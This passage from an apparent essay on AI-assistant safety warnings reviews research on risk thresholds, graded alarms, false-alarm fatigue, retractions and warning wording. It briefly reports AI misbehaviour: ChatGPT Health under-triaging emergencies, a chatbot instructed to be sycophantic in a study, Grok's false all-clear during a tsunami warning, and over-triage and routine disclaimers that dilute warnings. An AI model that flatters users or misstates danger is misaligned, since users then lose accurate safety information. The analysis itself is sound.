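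Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from an unstated preference against over-referral. This is plausible, but it rests on the same four emergency vignettes, and the researchers could not query the original product. Moving a threshold would normally add some false alarms, so part of the improvement may have come from the model applying its threshold more consistently. ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate, which a different threshold can't explain.

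Other chatbots err by overstating urgency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 763 of 786 wrong answers were too urgent, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between urgency levels.

One remedy is to state in the instructions how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and this works for some models. In the triage study, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely when they reasoned before answering. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but by less than instructed, especially at extreme ratios such as 100 to 1. This matters for warnings because a 1% threshold corresponds to a ratio of 99 to 1.

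In other experiments, models responded less to how serious an error would be. Liu and colleagues gave four older open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the records of 768 patients and asked them to rate each patient's risk of diabetes as high or low. They varied the phrasing and the stated seriousness of each kind of error. The models' internal activity contained information about both the risk and the seriousness of errors, but the answers shifted correctly as each kind of error became more serious in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and phrasing. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that several frontier models almost never declined to answer a question, even when the penalty for a wrong answer made declining the best choice. Declining to answer is a different task from triage, which may explain why these models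 seem less responsive than those in the triage study.

A home monitor may have to work without an internet connection, so it may depend on a small model. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that they often acted against their own stated probabilities, and changed those probabilities once the prompt mentioned payoffs. Training on worked examples of decisions made them much more coherent, including in subjects they had not trained on. The paper also describes training models to withhold a decision when the prompt left out one of the costs. That is sound in a benchmark, but an assistant that withholds a decision during a gas leak gives no warning.

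### Graded warnings

The cost-loss rule applies to each action separately. Checking a ketone level is less of a burden than seeing a doctor today, which is less of a burden than leaving home in the middle of the night, so an assistant can have a different threshold for each. It might say "check this" at a low probability, "see someone today" at a higher one and "leave now" when the danger is both likely and close. These are graded warnings, and engineers use the term "likelihood alarm" for a system that signals how likely the danger is.

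Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms in 1988. Participants did a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers for a signal. A simulated monitor used colours or a synthetic voice to indicate how likely a signal was. The alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and didn't necessarily add to the mental load. Bustamante and Bliss concluded from an experiment in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (2005) that people who know the likelihoods may respond to fewer alarms but are more likely to respond to the true ones. The benefit was clearest when people were busy.

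*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) reports how people respond to each level of a graded alarm. In the study, 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic while an alarm system checked 100 containers, of which about 30 were faulty. Each version of the system flagged 68 containers. With a single red alarm, which was right 43% of the time, students responded to 38 of the 68. With four levels (green for normal, then yellow, amber and red), they responded to all 16 red alarms, 12 of 18 amber warnings and only 1 of 34 yellow ones. They made fewer needless repairs than with the single alarm, but missed about as many faulty containers.

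Yellow warnings were right 18% of the time, so about six of those 34 containers were faulty. Ignoring the warnings was still sensible because the students lost two points for either a needless repair or a missed fault, so a repair was worthwhile only if a fault was more than 50% likely. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would ignore an 18% chance of carbon monoxide poisoning. But it suggests that they may treat the lowest warning level as an all-clear, which would be disastrous if a designer used that level for unlikely but lethal dangers.

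Some evidence also favors fewer warning levels. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) compared graded alarms with single alarms set at a low or a high threshold. People missed the fewest critical events with the high-threshold alarm. It failed to flag more of these events, but people responded so reliably when it went off that they still missed fewer overall. Designers of AI assistants should be cautious about copying this, because critical events made up 30% of cases and each participant dealt with the same alarm dozens of times, whereas a user may get one urgent warning from an assistant in a year.

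*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* suggests that the best alarm design depends on the system's accuracy. When the alarm had four levels, people searching baggage images got better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones as the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, but worse when it reached 90%. With a simple danger-or-safe alarm, they kept improving up to 90%. Only six people worked at each level of accuracy, so this is weak evidence at best.

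A graded system can also choose the wrong level. Google Research's *Android Earthquake Alerts* describes two phone alerts: "BeAware" for light shaking, and "TakeAction", which fills the screen and plays a loud sound, for stronger shaking. During the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, the system sent 500,000 BeAware alerts when it should have sent 10 million TakeAction alerts, according to Android Authority's *Google admits Android's earthquake alerts failed ahead of deadly quake* (2025). People who received a BeAware alert were warned of the wrong level of shaking, and millions of others apparently received no alert.

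Even an assistant's lowest level of warning should therefore name a specific action and the danger behind it. "Check your ketones now, because this could be ketoacidosis" is better than "You may want to keep an eye on this" because it gives the woman from the previous section something to do, and the result will raise or lower the estimated probability that she has ketoacidosis.

### When a cheap first step justifies a lower threshold

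The man with the boiler could step outside and call the gas emergency line from there. Suppose the inconvenience is 0.05, on the scale where a disrupted evening counts as 1 and the loss as 100. With k and q still at 0.5, the threshold falls from 2% to 1.05%. Making the action even easier can't bring the threshold below 1%, because the warning itself still has a downside.

A small request can lower that floor too. If one sentence is enough, k might be 0.1, and if stepping outside is easy, q might be 0.8. The threshold is then (0.05 + 0.125)/100, or just under 0.2%, about a tenth of its original value. The numbers are invented, but they show that an easy action justifies a much lower threshold only when the warning itself also imposes little burden.

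The action also has to prevent most of the loss. Opening a window is even less trouble than stepping outside, perhaps 0.02, but the boiler may keep producing gas while the man sits beside it. If an open window prevents only a fifth of the loss, B is 20 and the threshold is about 0.7%, more than three times as high as for going outside. He might also decide that the open window is enough and stay inside, in which case the advice could harm him. The assistant should therefore recommend opening the window only on the way out, and only if it takes no extra time.

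An earthquake alert can be worth sending even if it is unlikely to prevent an injury, because it only asks people to drop, take cover and hold on, which takes a few seconds. According to Physics World, Android phones received an average of 18 million TakeAction alerts a month during the study period. Of the more than 1.5 million people who answered a survey after an alert, 85% said they had felt shaking. People who felt nothing may have been less likely to answer, and most shaking injures nobody, so the share of alerts that prevented an injury must be far smaller than 85%.

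How difficult or dangerous a precaution is depends on the person and the hazard. Stepping outside is hard for someone who can't leave bed without help, and it could be fatal during a tornado.

### Pricing a death and trusting the probability

The rule requires only a ratio, so designers can set the threshold without putting a price on a life, which many people object to. They can decide how many needless warnings they would accept for each real danger. A threshold of 2% means accepting up to 49 needless warnings for each real one. In an example from the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, if losing a flock to wolves is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to prevent one attack.

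An assistant that sometimes warns and sometimes doesn't has a threshold, even if nobody sets a ratio. If it treated a life as infinitely valuable, it would have to send everyone with a headache to hospital, and people with strokes would wait behind them.

In a single conversation, the exact value assigned to the loss often doesn't change whether the assistant should warn. With the other values from the worked example, the threshold is 2% if the loss is 100 and 0.02% if it is 10,000. An assistant that puts the chance of carbon monoxide poisoning at 10% should warn in both cases, and one that puts it at one in a million should warn in neither. Designers need to debate the value only for probabilities between the two thresholds, although many cases will fall there over millions of conversations.

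Errors in the probability are harder to deal with. Most of the models in the triage study were poorly calibrated: their stated probabilities didn't match how often patients needed emergency care. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off from cases that experts have reviewed. If emergencies are common among patients whom the model rates at 5%, the developer can set the cut-off below 5% without correcting the model's probabilities. This works as long as the model ranks patients correctly by risk and the relationship between its stated probabilities and the actual rate of emergencies stays stable.

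Checking risk estimates takes many cases when the threshold for warning is low. Of 100 conversations with a true risk of 2%, two would be emergencies on average, so telling a 1% risk from a 3% risk requires reviewing many hundreds of conversations. A threshold that works for chest pain may not work for gas leaks, so each kind of danger would need its own.

Doubt about the probability alone isn't a reason to stay silent. If the assistant can't tell whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, and both seem equally plausible, it should use their average, about 5%, in the rule. That is well above 2%, so the assistant should warn.

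### Who pays for each mistake

So far C has stood for everyone's losses, but different people bear them. A user who goes to hospital needlessly loses an evening and perhaps a lot of money. If they call an ambulance, the crew loses time, and another patient may wait longer for help. If the AI told everyone flagged by the original detector in the table to call an ambulance, and half of them did, about 1,000 people would call one unnecessarily, along with 48 who needed it.

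A designer who counts only the user's costs will therefore set the threshold for "call an ambulance" too low. If a needless call costs everyone together 10 instead of 1, the threshold in the worked example rises from 2% to 11%. The threshold for "go outside" hardly changes, because going outside imposes no cost on others. So an assistant can recommend actions that the user can take alone when the probability is low, and recommend calling emergency services when it is higher.

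Other people can benefit too. The man's two children are asleep upstairs, and if having three people at risk triples the loss, the threshold falls to about 0.7%.

The developer may lose users annoyed by false alarms or be sued over a missed danger, but neither cost belongs in the formula. The cost k should include lost trust only to the extent that it makes people less safe later.

Users may also weigh the harms differently from the designer. Yamin and colleagues point out that different trade-offs can be reasonable for a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight. They recommend that a system ask about priorities when nobody has stated them, or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety. In an emergency there is rarely time to ask, so the system will usually have to use the default.

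Roulston and Smith argue that forecasters should give users the probability and let them decide, because a forecaster who gives only a yes-or-no warning is guessing at users' costs and tolerance for false alarms. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, report that earlier studies found people decided better with a numerical risk than with only a best guess, though still not as well as they could have. An assistant can give both the risk and a recommendation.

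For the woman with diabetes, missing a shift may mean missing the rent, which is much worse than a designer would have assumed. That could change what she decides, but the AI should still tell her about the danger, because she can't weigh the rent against a risk she doesn't know about. The man with the boiler may accept a risk for himself, but his children have had no say in it, so his willingness shouldn't raise the threshold for warning him.

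## What false alarms cost and how to correct one

In the cost-loss rule, k includes the trust lost through a needless warning, and the values used for it so far have been made up. Researchers who have tried to measure this loss disagree about its size. They also study two effects that are hard to tell apart by watching how people respond. The cry-wolf effect is a fall in trust or compliance that earlier false alarms cause. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response by people who hear many alarms, most of which need no action. Aesop's villagers ignore the boy because they no longer believe him, but a nurse who ignores the fortieth alarm of the morning may fully trust the monitor and have another patient to see.

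The evidence on both comes mainly from laboratories, hospitals, web browsers and tornado warnings, so applying it to an AI assistant is an inference.

### Evidence that false alarms weaken the response

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. Their physical fear response was weaker the second time. In a later version, the volunteers could protect themselves and had three successive warnings and three minutes to act. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. Because the experimenter had called off the first shock, the volunteers had good reason to think the next threat was empty too, whereas people whose hurricane turned away have no such reason to doubt the next hurricane.

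Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students answered a share of the alarms that roughly matched the share that were true. This is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike, because each is equally likely to be true. People should answer all of them or none, depending on whether that chance justifies a response. A person who answers a quarter of the alarms at random will miss about three-quarters of the real problems. Making alarms more urgent may offset some of the effect. Fallon (2004), in *Combating Cry Wolf*, found that people reacted more appropriately to spoken alarms they perceived as urgent, though this benefit would presumably wear off if every alarm sounded urgent.

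Hospitals have far more alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million in five intensive care units over 31 days. Most were silent, but the audible ones still averaged 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. They checked 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms and judged 89% false, meaning the patient did not have the rhythm the monitor reported. They did not measure how staff responded.

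*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) reports that 36 nurses filmed at work took longer to respond to alarms when there had been more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. Non-actionable alarms made up 87% of the total in intensive care and 99% on the ward. Many of these were correct (a child's heart rate had crossed the limit, for example), but nobody needed to act. Some of the slow responses may have been sensible, because a nurse who has just seen the child knows more than the monitor shows.

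Doctors who prescribe by computer get alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and they override most of them. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found override rates from 49% to 96%. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) judged about half of the overrides they sampled to be appropriate. For example, an alert may be correct that two drugs interact, but the doctor may know that this patient has taken both for years. The other half is worrying, because doctors who are used to overriding alerts also override ones that matter.

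People can stop noticing even a warning that has never been wrong, because their response to anything weakens as it repeats. This is called habituation. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they looked at computer security warnings over five days. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, phone users also became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions apps requested. The decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

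*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The paper estimated that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size. It concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

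Because this study measures deaths, it avoids the problem of people misreporting what they would do. But Simmons and Sutter only infer that people ignored warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways that a regression misses. The official definition of "false" also may not match people's own. Barnes reports that 75% of tornado warnings in 2008 were false, meaning that no tornado touchdown was confirmed in the warned area and period. Someone who sat in the basement while hail broke the windows and a tornado crossed the next county may not think of that warning as a false alarm.

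### Evidence that the effect is small or absent

In the summer of 1996, officials told coastal residents of South Carolina to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha and, less than two months later, for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed residents for *Crying Wolf* and found that the first false alarm had little influence on how they responded to the second warning.

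Surveys disagree about whether people are less likely to act on tornado warnings where false alarms are more common. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate, so it's unclear how the rate could have discouraged them from acting. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarm rate and protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Both surveys rely on what people say they did or would do.

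*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt the roads was unnecessary. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare. Slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decision quality. The stakes were only points and small payments, but the result suggests that designers who accept more missed hazards to avoid a few false alarms may gain nothing.

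### Why the findings differ

How often people hear alarms probably explains most of the disagreement. The effects are strongest where people face alarms all day, as nurses do, and weakest where alarms are rare enough that people remember them years later. South Carolina residents had two evacuation orders in one summer, which is a lot for hurricanes but very few compared with the alarms a nurse hears.

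The effort that each alarm demands is a less satisfying explanation. A needless evacuation, with its motel bill and lost wages, demands far more than a needless bleep, yet the hurricane study found little damage. Competing work may matter more than effort. A family deciding whether to evacuate gives the decision its full attention, whereas a nurse has to leave one patient to check on another. In laboratory work, giving people a way to check whether an alarm was valid sharply reduced the cry-wolf effect, however much effort the check took, but how busy they were did make a difference.

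*False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises that a false alarm usually won't reduce the public's response to the next warning if people know why it was false. It adds that information after the event can make people more willing to accept even repeated false alarms. When a hurricane turns north, people can see on television why the warning was false, but a heart monitor's alarm stops without any explanation. The briefing gives no figures for the benefit of explaining, so its advice is better read as expert judgement than as a measured effect.

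Mackie also describes how people who act on a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it, a loss that has nothing to do with probabilities. The man with the boiler might wake his children, stand with them in the rain while his neighbours watch, and then hear from the fire crew that the air is fine. He may be less willing to act on another warning, even if he accepts that the assistant was right to warn him.

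A given user may get an urgent warning from an assistant once a year or never, so these warnings resemble the hurricane warnings. Routine cautions about seeing a doctor or checking with a professional can appear several times a day, like the monitor alarms. The case for cutting routine cautions is therefore much stronger than the case for holding back urgent warnings.

### When people switch the alerts off

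The worst way people can respond to too many warnings is to switch them off, because they then miss the next real one. *Désactiver les alertes d'urgence sans fil* (Douvinet, Cain and Jaffrezic, 2026) reviews research on people who disable emergency alerts on their phones. The review found only one study that measured how many people do this, a RAND Corporation survey in the United States. Of its 80,171 respondents, 17% said they had turned alerts off. The rate was below 5% in six states and reached 29.5% in Texas.

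States that sent more alerts about abducted children tended to have more people who had opted out, although the pattern was not consistent. A correlation between states can't show that the alerts caused people to opt out. These alerts are accurate but not actionable for most people who receive them. The child really is missing, but most of the people whose phones go off at night are in bed and will never see the car.

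People also opt out because messages are unclear, alerts reach areas outside the danger zone, or the sound frightens them. Technical faults can also drive people to opt out. During Storm Goretti in January 2026, some people in France kept receiving the same notifications with the shrill tone through the night, and they exchanged tips on how to block them. Douvinet and colleagues also describe research by Sutton and Wood, who asked 122 emergency managers and 2,204 members of the public why alerts come to seem excessive. The answers included the strain of staying on guard, fear and its physical effects, and the tiredness of repeatedly deciding whether to act.

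A correct warning can still raise these worries. On 14 August 2026 the British government sent a "severe" alert to phones across England and Wales. In the Cabinet Office's *Emergency Alert to be sent to England and Wales* (2026), the minister Louise Haigh called it the most extensive use of the system in response to an active incident. The message, preserved on the UK Government's *Emergency Alert* (2026) page, warned of a very high risk of wildfires nationally and told people not to do anything that could start one, such as lighting a disposable barbecue.

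The danger was real, as fire crews were tackling 43 wildfires that day and one the day before had destroyed 19 homes in the West Midlands, according to a BBC report that Hiru News republished. But the government had promised in its *Frequently asked questions about emergency alerts* (2023) that alerts would only warn of "an immediate threat to life", and a spokesperson quoted in Sky News' *Revealed* (2026) described the system as "strictly reserved for threats to life". Someone in a city flat with no barbecue would find it hard to see a message about garden incinerators as that kind of warning.

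Thérèse Coffey, a former cabinet minister, was nine miles from a nuclear power station when she received the emergency alert on her phone. She had expected something much more specific and warned against "Peter cries wolf situations", Gecsoyler reports in *Alarmed by the alarm*. Frazer Rhodes, one of the system's architects, told the BBC that the alert "really has divided opinion" and that the government should set out when it will and won't use the system. By the end of the month, the BBC had published another report on the creators' doubts, which Modern Action lists as *Serious questions over use of UK emergency alerts, its creators say* (2026).

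Campaigners told the BBC that the same alert could expose the second phones that victims of domestic abuse hide from their abusers, and the government publishes instructions for opting out for this reason. Opting out is sometimes the safer choice. A home monitor or companion app that can sound an alarm on a silent phone poses the same risk.

Critics object that each use of a piercing alert tone for a milder event weakens its meaning, even when the message is accurate and the advice is good. If the tone has always meant "act now or you may die", people can respond before they've read a word. Douvinet and colleagues suggest keeping the sound for serious events, and only for their beginning. An assistant's special format for urgent warnings, such as a red box or an interrupting notification, can lose its meaning in the same way. If someone sees a red box about sunscreen one week, a red box about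 carbon monoxide the next week will have less effect.

Users of an assistant can opt out of warnings less visibly than phone owners do. They can mute its notifications, tell it to stop adding safety advice, or skip the last paragraph of every reply because it always contains a caution. The developer can count how many users mute notifications but may never notice that others are skipping the cautions.

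### Disclaimers, hotline messages and warning labels

A caution is informative only if it appears more often when there is danger than when there isn't. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1 conversation in 1,000 involves an emergency. If every reply about health includes "see a doctor if you're worried", the chance of an emergency is still 1 in 1,000 for a reader who sees it. If a caution appears in 90% of emergencies and 1% of other conversations, a reader who sees it should put the chance at about 8%. Removing a caution from harmless conversations can therefore help people in danger more than making it more forceful.

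*A Longitudinal Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that the share of language models' medical answers with a disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025, and describes this as a loss of protection. That concern is reasonable when the model can't judge the case and the reader doesn't realise it. But the woman with diabetes learns nothing about her ketones from a standard sentence about not being a doctor, and if she has read it many times before, she probably won't read it now.

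Hotline messages need more care. A crisis line's number is useful in itself, and someone may ignore it on Monday and call it on Thursday. The message becomes a problem when it doesn't match the risk, as with ChatGPT Health's inconsistent crisis-line banner. A user who got that banner after mentioning a sad film could reasonably conclude that certain words trigger it. Researchers have hardly studied whether repeated hotline messages lose their effect on people at risk, so developers shouldn't ration the number based on a study about web browsers. An assistant can keep the number easy to find at all times and, when someone seems to be in danger, offer it again in a sentence that refers to what they have said.

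Permanent labels are another kind of generic warning. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested them on 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, meaning it took the user's side whatever they had done. Some participants saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. One banner stated only that the chatbot was AI. Another added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

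The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels lowered participants' trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The chatbot had encouraged participants to think they were right, and none of the labels significantly changed how right they felt they had been or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

The paper's title somewhat overstates its results. Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting. For the two stronger labels, the confidence intervals for how right people felt include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. The changes in trust were hardly bigger than that. Still, a designer who adds a banner and sees trust scores move could easily conclude that the banner protects people, which the study does not support.

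Fatigue can't explain the result, since each participant saw one banner during one conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people don't see a general warning as applying to them. This explanation involves the personalizing step in Mileti and Sorensen's model. Someone who reads "This chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong" can assume they are right this time, just as the man who hears "faulty boilers can be dangerous" can blame his headache on a bad night. But the study concerned advice about quarrels, and a specific warning about immediate danger might work much better.

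### Why fewer warnings can protect more people

A warning protects someone only if the assistant detects the danger and the person then acts. If the action works, the share of people protected is the detection rate multiplied by the rate at which warned people act. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the trade-off between the two rates.

| Illustrative policy | Emergencies detected | People who act | Protected per 100 emergencies |
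|---|---|---|---|
| Warn broadly | 95% | 30% | 28.5 |
| Warn less often, and compliance rises greatly | 80% | 70% | 56 |
| Warn less often, and compliance rises slightly | 80% | 36% | 28.8 |
| Warn less often, and compliance stays the same | 80% | 30% | 24 |
| Warn broadly, but drop the routine disclaimers | 95% | 40% | 38 |

The second policy misses 15 more emergencies than the first but protects almost twice as many people. It would still protect more people with a smaller rise in compliance. When detection falls from 95% to 80%, compliance has to rise by more than about 19% (95/80), which here means from 30% to just under 36%. The required rise is smaller for a detector with well-separated scores. With the one described earlier, raising the warning threshold removed three-quarters of the false alarms and lost only 8 of the 95 emergencies it had caught, so a rise in compliance of about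 9% would make up for the loss.

The result depends mainly on whether people would comply more often if they received fewer urgent warnings. The students who matched their responses to the reliability of the alarms suggest that compliance could rise a great deal. But if people respond to these warnings as they do to hurricane evacuation orders, or to tornado warnings in Lim and colleagues' surveys, a designer who cuts them will end up in the fourth row of the table, with more people unprotected and no benefit. The table also assumes that the emergencies a stricter assistant misses are no worse than the ones it catches. The missed emergencies may well be the unusual cases, in which the person has no other clue that anything is wrong.

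Dropping routine disclaimers, the last row, is the most attractive option because it doesn't reduce detection. No study has measured whether it would raise compliance with urgent warnings from 30% to 40%, or at all, but it would take little effort to try. A developer who wants people to take urgent warnings seriously should remove the routine ones first, and only then consider raising the threshold for urgent ones, based on measurements of what users do.

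### How to end or retract a warning

After issuing a warning, authorities often say nothing when the danger passes, or send a message that is useful only to emergency managers. *Are we safe yet?* (2025), an experiment with 815 residents of Portland, Oregon, compared ways to end an alert. Participants read an alert about an earthquake, a bomb threat or a wildfire. Some then received no follow-up. Others read a message about the alert's status, for example that it had expired or that officials had cancelled it. A third group read that the danger was over and what they could now do or stop doing.

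Either kind of follow-up made the messages easier to understand and act on, reduced fear and anger, and made the organisation that sent them seem more credible and open. Most participants preferred the message about the danger and the action, which did significantly better than the message about the alert on many of these measures. But participants were reacting to an imaginary event, and nobody measured whether people would respond better to a later warning. Participants were also told that a hazard had ended, rather than that the alert had been a mistake, which is harder to admit.

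On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert during a drill. The agency announced on social media after about 13 minutes that there was no missile, but took 38 minutes to send a correction to the phones that had received the alert. In *Report and Recommendations* (2018), the Federal Communications Commission found that the agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert because it had not foreseen that it might send one. DeYoung and colleagues studied people's reactions and found that some had become fatalistic during the alert and some had lingering symptoms of traumatic stress. The correction told people that there was no threat and that the alert was a false alarm, but it did not explain how the false alarm had happened, which people had to learn from the news.

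The same problem arose seven years later in Los Angeles County, while large fires were burning there. On 9 January 2025, an evacuation warning meant for people near the Kenneth Fire, on the county's north-western edge, went to phones throughout the county, which has almost ten million people. It referred to "your area" without naming the fire or a place, so people many miles away couldn't tell it wasn't for them. About 20 minutes later, the county told people to disregard the message because it applied only to the Kenneth Fire. Some phones kept receiving stray alerts in the following days. Congressman Robert Garcia's *Sounding the Alarm* (2025) traced the error to location data that failed to upload properly, probably because of a network fault.

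That correction was faster and more informative than Hawaii's, but "disregard" is a risky word to use about one warning when others still apply. The Palisades and Eaton fires were still burning, and some recipients were under real evacuation orders. A correction sent while other warnings are in force should name the warning it withdraws and list the ones that remain.

An assistant's correction should say what has changed, what to do now, and why it gave the warning. Suppose the fire crew measures the air in the man's house and finds no carbon monoxide. The assistant could write, "The crew found no carbon monoxide, so you can take the children back in when the crew says it's safe. Leave the boiler off until an engineer has checked it. I told you to get out because a yellow flame and a headache can both be signs of the gas." The instruction about the boiler matters most, because he may be so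 relieved that he turns the heating back on.

The assistant shouldn't tell him that there was never any gas, because it may have cleared before the crew arrived if he switched the boiler off and left the door open on his way out. It also shouldn't lift the warning just because his headache has gone, since he would be expected to feel better outdoors if the house were full of carbon monoxide. It should withdraw its advice only when the remaining risk has fallen below the level at which it would have warned him. Grok's false all-clear during the Hawaii tsunami warning shows how much harm a premature all-clear could do.

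Sometimes the assistant has simply made an error, for example by telling someone that an evacuation order covers their street when it covers the next town. It should then correct the instruction first, because the person may already be loading the car, and afterwards state what it got wrong. "I misread the map. The order covers the area north of the river, and your street is south of it" gives the user a reason to think that the next warning could be right. A vague apology for any confusion doesn't. (Whether people forgive such errors less readily in an AI than in a person is a separate question.)

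A correction should reach everyone who got the warning, by the same route. If a home monitor woke the whole household with a siren, a note in one person's app isn't enough. An assistant that can't reach users after they close the conversation should say in the original warning who can give the all-clear, such as the fire crew or the gas emergency line.

If the assistant had good reason to warn the user but there turned out to be no danger, it shouldn't apologize, because that would teach the user that acting on the warning was a mistake. Suppose the woman with diabetes goes to the emergency department, where blood tests show raised ketones but not ketoacidosis, and she tells the assistant that she lost a night's pay. It can acknowledge the loss and explain that she needed the hospital's blood test because her home readings couldn't rule out ketoacidosis. She should follow the hospital's plan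 for managing her insulin while she is ill. If her ketones are high again next month, she should go back, even though this time she only had a stomach bug.

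## What the message should say

Most research on how to word warnings concerns the short alerts that US authorities send to phones, so applying its findings to an AI assistant is an inference.

### The five elements of a complete warning

Mileti and Sorensen's review found that a warning should give its source, the hazard, the location, the time, and guidance on what to do. Mileti later added the hazard's likely impact, according to *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023), a phrase book for people who write alerts. If a warning leaves out any of these, readers have to look for it elsewhere.

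PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* gives "Fire approaching. Evacuate now" as an example of a bad alert. It states the hazard and the action to take, but not where the fire is, who is sending the warning or which way to drive. The improved version is from the county fire department. It says that the fire is near a named housing estate, that wildfires can kill, that people should go south on one highway, and that fire has already blocked another road.

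Most real alerts are closer to the bad example. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,080 alerts that US authorities sent to phones between 2012 and April 2022. It excluded National Weather Service alerts, missing-person alerts, tests, updates and messages in Spanish. Alerts were limited to 90 characters until 2019, when the limit rose to 360, but many authorities kept sending the short kind. The figures in the table come from Olson's presentation of the results, which has the same title.

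| Element | What the reader wants to know | In 90-character alerts | In 360-character alerts | In all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Am I at risk? | 81.2% | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| Hazard | What is happening? | 70.3% | 80.6% | 73.5% |
| Guidance | What should I do? | 64.0% | 88.0% | 71.4% |
| Time | When will it happen, and when should I act? | 32.8% | 53.5% | 39.2% |
| Source | Who is sending this? | 26.6% | 52.1% | 34.5% |
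| All five | | 2.9% | 21.1% | 8.5% |

More than a quarter of the alerts gave no instruction. Only 22% described the hazard rather than just naming it, and only 14% specified when to act. The longer format helped, but nearly four in five longer alerts were still incomplete, so lack of space was only part of the problem.

### A phrase book for warnings

Officials often write alerts in a hurry while doing other work, so *The Warning Lexicon* is meant to give them statements to use instead of writing their own during a disaster. The paper took apart 470 alert templates from eight US metropolitan areas. Fifteen specialists checked the facts, and communication experts then reviewed the language. The communication experts removed "stay away from sick people", for example, because it could stigmatise people and because nobody can reliably tell who is sick. The lexicon covers 48 hazards, with 93 statements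 about their impact and 112 protective actions.

*The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared messages built from the lexicon with the kind that authorities already send. In the experiment, 973 New Yorkers each read one message about a blackout, an infectious disease, a police incident, heavy snow or a chemical release. Some read a lexicon message, some a complete existing message, and some an existing message with elements missing. The lexicon messages scored highest on understanding, belief and self-efficacy, which is people's confidence that they can follow the message's instructions. *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) reports that they also did better in a repeat of the experiment with 1,676 people in five other cities.

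The New York experiment found no difference in the other five of its eight outcomes. People who read the lexicon messages were no more likely to feel that the danger applied to them or to find it easy to decide what to do. They also wanted just as much additional information, so the experiment provides no evidence that these messages would shorten milling.

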